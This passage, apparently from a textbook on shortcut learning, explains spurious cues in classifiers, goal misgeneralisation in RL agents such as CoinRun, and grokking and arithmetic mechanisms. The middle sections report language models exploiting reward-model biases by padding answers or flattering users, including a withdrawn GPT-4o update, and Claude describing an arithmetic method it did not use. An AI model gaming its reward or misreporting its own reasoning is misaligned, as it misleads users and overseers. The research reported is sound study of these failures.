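5. The researchers calculate p(y | edited pair) − p(y | original pair), where y is the label linked to the pattern and p is the probability the classifier gives it. If the average is clearly negative, they conclude that the classifier relied on the pattern.

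To test whether a classifier relies on the word "never", one could change "The man never left the house" to "The man stayed in the house". If the predicted probability of a contradiction falls, the classifier was responding to the word and not only to the meaning.

The procedure found ten patterns in MultiNLI, including word overlap and negation. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although this combination raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold in the data. We therefore can't conclude that a model uses a clue just because the clue is strong in the data.

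Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the method on film reviews, where sentiment words predict the label for a legitimate reason. They tested 13 word patterns across two datasets and found that BERT relied on none of them in the same way. Sentiment words in film reviews are like "delicious" in Eisenstein's restaurant reviews. An edit that keeps the sentiment has to replace one word of praise with another, so the prediction should hardly change.

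The patterns can also supply the group labels needed for remedies such as last-layer retraining. On a large set of online comments, where mentions of minority groups are a misleading clue to abuse, retraining with these labels raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work with hand-made labels had reached 70.1%. Last-layer retraining did not help on HANS, but giving less weight to sentence pairs whose labels can be predicted from the clues raised BERT's score by 12.6 points, to 65.0%.

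Rewriting a sentence to remove one word can alter its length or style, and UNMASK often removes several patterns at once, so the measured effect may be larger than any single pattern's contribution. An edit can also change the correct label, though in a check of 100 edits the label stayed the same in 94. The method can't find clues too subtle to express as a short program.

For questions about images, the equivalent test would keep the question and swap the image for one with a different right answer. A model that answered from the wording alone would give the same answer for both images. The test is harder to apply to Centaur, because the right answer is whatever people would choose. If researchers changed the rewards in the garden task, they would have to run the new version with real participants to tell whether Centaur's predictions had changed correctly.

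## Agents and reward models that learn a stand-in for the goal

Unlike Centaur, which predicts people's choices, models called agents make their own choices. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning. The agent observes its situation, takes an action, and sometimes receives a number called a reward. Training makes the actions that led to a high total reward more likely. The agent isn't told what earned the reward, so it can learn to pursue something that merely coincided with the reward.

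### A coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for testing agents on levels they haven't seen. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin at the far right. The coin provides the only reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels where the coin was always next to the right-hand wall. They then tested it on new levels with the coin in random reachable places. The agent still dodged the monsters, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

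Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment with 50,000 test levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. The coin is often on the way to the wall, so a crude policy that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may simply reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the final wall with the coin in plain view behind it. The original experiment used a different baseline, so the two teams' rates are not directly comparable.

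Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failures, and higher shares helped more. A reader commenting on an earlier account of the work, jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, read the chart as showing that failures fell to a third. In Waterbirds, 5% of the training examples were exceptions, but the network still relied on backgrounds. One possible reason is that Waterbirds has only 240 exceptions, few enough to memorise, whereas 2% of 100,000 levels is 2,000.

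Varying the reward's position a little during training does not always stop an agent from relying on location. In a maze with cheese in the top right corner as the reward, the agent kept using the location as a guide until the cheese could appear in quite a large region around the corner. In CoinRun, by contrast, the web page *coinrun videos* shows an agent that learned to collect the coin wherever it was after training with it anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level.

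### The wrong goal, pursued with skill

As with cows and grass, two things always occurred together in training, and the model learned the apparently easier one. Here, though, the spurious correlation affected what the agent pursued but left its skills intact. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

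An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that breaks down. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order often went first. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which would usually earn a reward of about zero. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the partner expertly and did far worse than an agent moving at random.

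Under the definition used here, from Shah, Varma and colleagues, an agent has a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, whether or not anything inside it represents that goal. Several goals can therefore fit the same behaviour. The CoinRun agent might have been heading for the wall or just moving right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so it had learned a different stand-in for the coin from the part that chooses actions.

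Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test of whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some goal or by a fixed set of reactions. In a grid world, the test gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directed behaviour to paths that led to the goal's old location, and 6.7% to paths that mostly wandered at random. Their definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires low reward, but *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition doesn't specify how low.

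### A brake light that predicts braking

An agent can also learn by imitation, without any reward. The developer records an expert's observations and actions, and trains a network to predict the actions from the observations. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the risk with a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network given only the view of the road learns to brake for pedestrians, but one that is also given the view of the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on.

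Suppose a network learns to drive from a recording of 1,000 video frames. The driver stops five times, braking for 20 frames each time, and a light visible in each frame shows whether the driver was braking in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it, so it makes 10 errors and is 99% accurate. It would do equally well on held-out recordings of the same driver. But once the network controls the car, the light comes on only if the network has already braked, so a car that starts with the light off never brakes.

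The brake light is an effect of braking, and it predicts braking in the next frame because whatever made the driver brake is usually still there. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the hazard on the road as a confounder, since it both makes the driver brake and turns on the light. The extra input makes the network perform worse because it contains an easy cue that works only while the expert is driving.

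The brake light is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect in five simulated tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the network's input. In the video game Pong, they displayed that action as a number on the screen. The network given the number predicted the expert's moves better on held-out data but played worse. They also cite an experiment by other researchers in a realistic driving game, in which some networks received the car's past positions.

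| Input | Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The networks drove worse when they predicted better, which is hard to explain as ordinary overfitting. However, the collision counts varied a lot, and the experiment did not directly test whether the networks were copying past actions.

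De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find out which inputs the expert's actions depend on, by letting the network act:

1. In each training example, hide a random subset of the inputs and tell the network which ones are missing. One network then learns a policy for every subset.
2. Let the network perform the task with different subsets, and record the total reward each time.
3. Estimate how much each input adds to the reward or takes from it, try promising subsets more often, and keep the best one.

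Acting breaks the link between the cue and the hazard, so policies that rely on the cue get less reward. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so the method assumes that the inputs' contributions add up. On two control tasks, it identified the right inputs and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of attempts. In Pong, it kept the ball and paddles and discarded the number. Asking the expert what to do when the policies disagreed also helped on the control tasks, but not on the video games.

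The method needs inputs that separate the causes from the misleading cues, and results were worse when the researchers mixed the inputs together. They tested it only in fairly simple simulations. Trying out a policy that might never brake would be dangerous on a real road.

### Reward models and longer answers

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to every question, so developers of language models often learn a reward from people's judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and a network called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers with high scores. The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

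P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the score. Training adjusts the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

Suppose the answers in each pair differ by 100 words, and people choose the longer one 60% of the time. A reward model that could detect only length would fit these choices best by scoring the longer answer about 0.41 points higher, which is log(0.6/0.4). If it adds about 0.004 points per word, an answer that is 500 words longer gets about 2 extra points. That score predicts that people would prefer the longer answer 88% of the time, although nobody compared answers that differed by so much. A language model trained to maximize this score can raise it by adding words, whether or not they are useful.

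Real reward models respond to content as well as length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding that the relationship between length and score flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or parts of words). It also notes that some of the correlation is legitimate, because longer answers can contain more useful information. Removing all of the correlation would therefore penalise good explanations along with padding.

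Formatting and agreement with the user are other possible cues. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), a paper on correcting reward models, cites earlier work on bias towards formats such as lists and emojis. Agreement became a problem in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after users reported that it praised dangerous decisions and endorsed delusions. OpenAI attributed this behavior to an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

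*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tested this kind of bias by adding sycophantic phrases to part of a preference dataset, so that the phrases strongly but unreliably predicted the better answer. The standard Bradley–Terry model was generally less accurate on natural examples than the two alternatives tested, especially when much of the data contained the phrases. The experiment shows that reward models can learn this cue, but it doesn't measure how much they learn it from ordinary data.

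### Correcting the scores

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) reviews several corrections for length. Developers can balance the comparisons so that longer answers aren't preferred more often, or subtract a penalty for each word. ODIN learns separate scores for quality and length, and discards the length score before training the language model. Crome, which isn't limited to length, adds edited answers that train the reward model to distinguish real improvements from changes of style. Combining several reward models reduces exploitation of their errors but doesn't eliminate it, because the models often share errors.

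A correction can fail on new kinds of data. *One Bias After Another* (2026) used a probe for length to adjust the scores of three reward models that had already been trained to avoid length bias. Before the adjustment, the rank correlations between score and length were 0.27 to 0.37, though part of this correlation may reflect real differences in quality. On data unlike the data used to fit the probe, the adjustment raised one model's correlation from 0.369 to 0.441 and made no significant difference to the other two.

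Correcting one bias can also lead the language model to exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes research in which training a language model to exploit either length or agreement increased both. A detector for one kind of exploitation also recognised the other, so the two may share much of the reward model's internal representation. This is a reason to correct several biases together. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) attempts this by separating the features that determine people's preferences from those that only accompany them. It reports scores substantially less sensitive to both length and agreement than those of strong alternatives.

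### Whether the goal was really wrong

In training, running to the end earned the CoinRun agent every reward that seeking the coin would have. Arguably, then, the agent made no mistake, and its goal was "wrong" only relative to what the designers intended. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes this ambiguity precise. If two goals have the same set of best policies in every training situation, training may produce a capable agent that pursues either one. Similarly, underspecified training can produce image classifiers with equal scores but different rules.

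Researchers who study these failures largely accept that the feedback can be correct. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that the reward in CoinRun was correct, because the agent received it if and only if it collected the coin. Shah, Varma and colleagues likewise call such feedback underspecified, not incorrect. A reward model that favours padding differs because, like a health-cost predictor used to measure need, it gives wrong feedback. But people who deploy an agent depend on it to do what they intended, so they have a practical problem, whoever is to blame, if training didn't distinguish that from something else.

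The objection also doesn't cover every case. Shah, Varma and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present. In longer tests, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. The agent had received rewards for apples and never for shields, so its training contained the information needed to tell the two goals apart. Training with 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, fixed the problem.

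More varied training works if developers know what to vary, but many conditions stay fixed without anyone noticing. Shah, Varma and colleagues suggest keeping several models that fit the training data and asking a person when they disagree, though this could mean asking too often. Armstrong and colleagues tried something similar in CoinRun. Their method used unrewarded test levels to find two possible goals, and a person chose between them. After further training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The method is proprietary to their company, which makes the result hard for others to check.

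Another approach changes which levels the agent trains on. An agent's regret on a level is the best possible reward minus the reward it gets. If the coin is away from the wall in only 1% of levels, ignoring it lowers the average reward by at most 1%, but the regret is large on each level where the agent misses it. Training that favours high-regret levels therefore concentrates on these, much as group DRO does on the worst group. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, an agent that minimises its largest regret can't misgeneralise in this way. In grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust than training on random levels, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. They still need a source of levels that includes some where the two goals conflict.

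Predicting which goal an agent will learn would also help developers. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some on one target and others on two in sequence. They then offered the agents pairs of objects in new combinations. Each agent's choices roughly fitted the Bradley–Terry formula, with one score per object. Scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

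Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained on a yellow line favoured colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young also found that features of the first target kept their value after training on the second. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent learned less about the second target's new feature, an effect that resembles gradient starvation. Reversing the order of the targets could significantly change the agent's final preference.

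## A small network that learns modular addition

Several goals can fit everything an agent does in training, and nobody can list all the levels where they would lead to different behaviour. Modular addition, or arithmetic on a clock face, avoids this difficulty because the rule is easy to state and researchers can test a network on every possible question.

Seven hours after eight o'clock, it is three o'clock, because 7 + 8 is 15 and subtracting a full turn of 12 leaves 3. Modular addition works the same way for a clock with any number of hours, P. The answer for two numbers a and b is the remainder after dividing a + b by P. A clock with 97 hours has 97², or 9,409, ordered pairs of numbers to add.

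### Accuracy that arrives late

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on part of such a table and tested them on the rest. The researchers also used other operations, such as division modulo 97, where x/y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y. The networks were transformers, the kind used in language models, with about 400,000 weights. Each number was represented by an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 8 comes after 7.

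In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, the network trained on half the table for division and got nearly all of the training examples right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it did little better than chance until about step 100,000, and it took almost a million steps to become nearly perfect. They named this delayed improvement grokking. Anyone who had stopped the run at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

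The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. In one task, when the training set was 25% to 30% of the table, using 1% less data raised the median time to generalise by 40% to 50%. With much larger training sets, accuracy on training and unseen examples rose more or less together. For the formula x³ + xy² + y, however, networks never generalised within the time allowed, even with 95% of the table.

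### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how such a network gets its answers by examining the weights of one that they had trained on 30% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. They found that it adds numbers by rotating around a circle:

1. Convert a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. This places each number on a circle.
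2. Combine them using two identities from school trigonometry:
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give every possible answer c the score
 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).
4. Repeat this for several values of k, add up the scores, and choose the answer with the highest total.

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the highest score goes to the c that equals a + b, ignoring any full turns.

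On an ordinary clock with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. Seven o'clock is at 210°, with a cosine of −0.866 and a sine of −0.5. Eight o'clock is at 240°, with a cosine of −0.5 and a sine of −0.866. The identities give

cos(w(a + b)) = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0
sin(w(a + b)) = 0.25 + 0.75 = 1,

which is the point at 90°, or three o'clock. The answer 3 therefore scores 1. Its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, the answers 6 and 12 score 0, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

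One value of k is enough for a 12-hour clock, but with 113 numbers the best wrong answer would score 0.998 and the right answer 1, so a tiny error could change the result. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that is close to the right one on one of these circles is usually far from it on another. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer only about 2.6.

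### Testing the explanation by editing the network

Someone who looks for sine waves in thousands of weights may find some by chance, so Nanda and colleagues tested whether the network depended on them. The network's last step uses ten directions in the internal activity, a cosine and a sine for each value of k. When the researchers kept only these ten, the loss halved. When they removed only these ten, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

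They also replaced 433 of the 512 units in the network's middle layer with short formulas, each built from sines and cosines with a single value of k. This raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged.

Changing the calculation gives firmer evidence than finding a pattern in it, as with the edited X-rays. Nanda and colleagues examined one network most closely and found broadly similar results in networks with different depths, training sets and values of P.

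### From memorised answers to the rule

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They used two measures:

- The restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the network's output. It falls as the rotation method improves.
- The excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when the researchers remove only those five frequencies. It rises as the network comes to depend on rotation, since memorised answers hardly need them.

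Together with the ordinary losses, these divide training into three phases. An epoch is one pass through the training set.

| Phase | Epochs | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Training loss fell, while test loss and restricted loss stayed high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while training and test loss stayed flat |
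| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss fell suddenly and the weights shrank sharply |

The network had therefore been building the rotation method for thousands of epochs before its test accuracy improved. Accuracy jumped suddenly when the network lost the memorised answers, which had presumably been interfering with its answers to unseen sums.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, seems to drive this change. It shrinks each weight slightly at every step, so a weight stays large only if the loss keeps pushing it back up. Storing about 3,800 separate answers takes larger weights than one calculation that covers them all, so the penalty favours the rotation method even when both fit the training data perfectly. In the XOR problem, memorising the exceptions can remove the signal to learn the right rule. Memorising also left almost no error in this network, but weight decay kept changing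 it.

Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Power and colleagues' million-step run generalised without weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only cause. That run used small random batches, and they suggest that the noise from such batches also helps networks generalise. In their other experiments, weight decay more than halved the amount of data needed, compared with most alternatives.

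The two measures can't predict when a new network will generalise, because computing them requires knowing the finished algorithm. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically derive such measures at the end of training and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

### When grokking occurs

Later work supports the explanation based on weight size. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) argues that a delay occurs only if the network can memorise its training data and needs much larger weights to memorise it than to follow the rule. Modular multiplication meets this condition, and all 20 networks trained on it grokked. In sparse parity, the answer depends on the product of a few inputs hidden among irrelevant ones, as in the XOR problem. This task does not meet the condition, and training and test accuracy rose together.

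*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a related account by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising mechanism competes with a more efficient general one. Their account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when trained further on a much smaller dataset. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) finds that weight decay acts as a threshold for the sine and cosine structure to form.

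Networks can learn modular addition without the delay. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses only 20% of the sums modulo 97 for training because networks trained on larger shares generalise without it. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) greatly shortens or eliminates the delay by restricting the network's design to fit the symmetries of the task. But this requires knowing something about the rule in advance, and developers usually lack that knowledge when they work with photographs or hospital records.

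Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in image, language and molecule tasks, and eliminated it in arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in other methods, including linear regression. They also induced it in algorithmic tasks by adding inputs that contained spurious information.

These experiments show that grokking can happen in many settings, but not that it is common in ordinary training. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that researchers have observed it in only a limited number of classification tasks. A developer whose network does badly on new data therefore has little reason to expect that a thousand times more training will fix the problem.

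### The clock and the pizza

A network can also get every modular sum right without using Nanda and colleagues' algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. Standard transformers used the rotation method, which the researchers called the Clock. The Clock requires multiplying sines by cosines, which a transformer can do with attention, the part that moves information between positions in the input. When the researchers fixed the attention so it could not respond to the input, the network used a different method, which they called the Pizza.

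The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but it uses the midpoint between a and b. On an ordinary clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and their midpoint lies just inside the rim at half past seven. 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint lies just inside the rim at half past one. All pairs that add up to 3 have midpoints on the line through these two points and the centre. The network can find the answer by working out which line the midpoint is on, which requires absolute values but no multiplication.

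This method has a weakness. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. In general, the Pizza gives answer c the score

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is 0.97 for 7 and 8, 0.26 for 5 and 10, and zero for 1 and 7.

Zhong and colleagues used the extra factor to tell the methods apart. The score of the right answer should depend on how far apart a and b are in a Pizza network, but not in a Clock network. When they isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. Using several circles compensated for this network's weak scores on nearly opposite pairs, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is usually closer together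 on another. The network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle and 91.4% with three.

Many networks used neither method in a recognisable form. Among one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy on unseen sums, only 34% met a fairly strict criterion for placing the numbers on circles. Among those with two to four layers, 6% to 12% did. Zhong and colleagues also found numbers arranged along lines and more complicated curves, but left the analysis of these networks for later work. Nanda and colleagues' explanation is well supported for the networks they studied, but other networks with the same accuracy may work differently.

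### Arithmetic in language models

A language model learns arithmetic from the problems in its training text, alongside everything else. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four language models, including Llama3-8B, answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They ran a model on one problem, replaced the activity of a single part with its activity on a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. About 200 units in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to explain most of the model's success.

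Most of these units respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active in subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every answer in that range. Suppose that, for 226 − 68, a second unit raises the scores of answers from 140 to 160 and a third raises the scores of answers that end in 8. Only 158 is raised by all three, so it gets the highest score, although none of the units has calculated the subtraction. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and they matched 91% of the important units to at least one heuristic.

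To test this, they switched off all the units for one heuristic at a time. On sums where the heuristic applied, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it usually fell less on other sums. In Pythia-6.9B, another of the models, switching off 25 relevant units in each layer reduced accuracy almost to zero. Llama3-8B's wrong answers are harder to explain. The model had heuristics for the sums it got wrong, but they gave the right answer slightly less total support.

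Saved versions of Pythia-6.9B show that the heuristics developed gradually and that no other method preceded them, at least as far back as the earliest version that was good at arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that a general method later replaced them, the way rotation replaced memorised answers in the small network. But people defined the categories of heuristics, so the analysis could have missed a method that doesn't fit them. The models also read a number such as 226 as a single symbol. The researchers warn that models that read digits separately might work differently, because the methods people use depend on separating the digits.

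In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get a number near 92. Another path finds the last digit by adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 to get a number ending in 5. Together they give 95.

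When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. The trace contained no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learns to describe arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to do arithmetic separately. Its description is therefore poor evidence of how it calculates.

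The part of the model that handles "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model has to predict the year. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this part with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model predicted 1998. The model can therefore reuse a heuristic for last digits on a new question, although the heuristic is not a complete rule for addition.

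These traces come from a simplified copy of the model, and the researchers check them by editing the original. They say the method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose successful cases to present. The trace of 36 + 59 shows that the model can add this way, but not how often it does.

### Many heuristics or one rule

No test on a table of sums can distinguish the rule for addition from a set of heuristics that gets every sum in the table right, or from a complete list of the answers. But a list is useless for sums that are missing from it, and Nanda and colleagues' network learned from 30% of the table and filled in the rest. Heuristics can also help with missing sums. Of the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, 200 add a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and a model could learn the last digit of the answer from a few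 of these and apply it to the others.

The internal difference is also one of degree. The rotation method adds up scores from five circles, much as Llama3-8B adds up support from many units, and no single circle separates the answers well. But each circle gives its highest score to the right answer for every pair of numbers. In a Pizza network, each circle is nearly useless for some pairs, so the network relies on the other circles for those. Each unit in Llama3-8B applies to only some sums, and sometimes doesn't respond even to those.

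Two heuristics can also amount to a rule if they fit together exactly. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in a given digit, such as 5, so Claude's two paths would always give the right answer if the estimate narrowed it down to the correct ten consecutive numbers. Researchers would have to test many sums to find out whether the paths do that for all two-digit sums.

One common test of whether a model has learned a rule is to give it longer numbers. A person who knows how to carry can add numbers with 30 digits, but a model with heuristics for results below 1,000 probably can't. A model that fails this test may still have learned a rule for the original table. Nanda and colleagues' network has no symbol for 113 or any larger number, so it can't be tested this way. Its rule applies only to addition modulo 113, but it covers every pair of numbers in that table.

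Another test is to damage the network and see which answers get worse. If it uses rotation, removing one circle should lower the right answer's score by the same amount for every sum. If it uses heuristics, removing one heuristic should mainly affect the sums it applies to, as Nikankin and colleagues found.

Researchers can train a network this small from scratch, so they could also withhold a whole region of the table. Power et al. and Nanda et al. chose their training sums at random, so almost every unseen sum had similar ones in the training set. Suppose a network for ordinary addition never saw a sum with a result between 150 and 180 in training. It would have no examples from which to learn a heuristic for that range, so correct answers there would be much better evidence of a general rule than the same accuracy on sums withheld at random.

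## A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

A network that adds numbers modulo 113 can answer only one kind of question, so researchers can't test whether it could reuse what it has learned to answer another. With planetary orbits they can. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which made it possible to predict planets' positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of gravitation,

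F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²,

where F is the force between a planet and the sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where a planet will be, but calculating the force on it takes Newton's law. If a network can predict positions, testing it on forces is therefore a way to find out whether it has a world model.

### From positions to forces

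In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of either a week or six months. They then trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each position from the earlier ones. On solar systems outside the training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999.

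A high R² is easy to get here because a planet often moves only a little between observations. Based on the paper's error figures, repeating a planet's last position would give an R² of about 0.998, where always guessing the average position in its orbit would give 0. But the transformer had clearly learned a great deal about orbits. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of repeating the last position, and still about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

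The researchers next fine-tuned the network, continuing its training on a new task. They gave it the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system, with the true force at 1% of the points, and trained it to predict the force at the rest. Its predictions were poor. A much simpler method, which only finds the two most similar known cases, did well when given the true masses, positions and velocities.

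In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law the network's predictions followed. They repeated the search on five samples of predictions and got five different formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

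Three of the five formulas don't include the distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when the researchers ran it on the simpler method's predictions.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. However, a single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the samples were drawn at random from the same test data. The five formulas are therefore better evidence that no short formula fits the predictions than that the network switches between five laws, but in either case it had not learned to apply Newton's law.

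The force on a planet depends on its mass, but the mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun, so nobody could work out the force from the positions alone. This is a possible objection to the test, and the researchers partly addressed it by including two true forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Only the distance changes within an orbit, so a network that used Newton's law could have calculated the other forces from those two. The researchers also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion depends on both masses. For that network, the search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

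They tried a small version of the test on three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data certainly covered Newton's law. Each model received an orbit with 450 points and the force at ten of them, but the prompt didn't identify those numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now more than a year old.

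### The inductive bias probe

A network might fail to predict forces for some incidental reason, so Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test. It relies on inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some of the many functions that fit the same data. If a network has learned that inputs belong to certain states, such as positions on a board, then a few examples of a new task should lead it to a function that depends on those states. The test, which they call an inductive bias probe, has four steps:

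1. Choose the world model to test for, which assigns a state φ(x) to every input x.
2. Create many small datasets in which the answer depends only on the state. If the number of states is finite, toss a coin for each state and give all inputs in that state the same label, 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset D. Call the result m_D.
4. Compare the predictions of m_D for pairs of new inputs, x and x′.

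Let same(x, x′) be 1 if m_D(x) = m_D(x′) and 0 otherwise. The two scores are

R-IB = average of same(x, x′) over pairs with φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − average of same(x, x′) over pairs with φ(x) ≠ φ(x′),

where both averages also run over the datasets. R-IB measures whether the network respects states by treating equal ones alike, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes different ones.

Suppose the inputs are lists of steps along a line, starting at position 1. "Right" and "right, right, left" both lead to position 2, while "right, right" leads to position 3. A network that tracks the position always gives the two lists that lead to position 2 the same label. Since coin tosses decide the labels, it also gives "right, right" that label in half of the datasets. A network that looks only at the last step always gives "right" and "right, right" the same label, and it gives "right, right, left"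 that label in half of the datasets.

| What the network uses | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| The position | 1 | 0.5 |
| Only the last step | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nothing (every list gets the same label) | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows why the test needs both scores. Even a perfect network gets a D-IB of only 0.5 here, which is why Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

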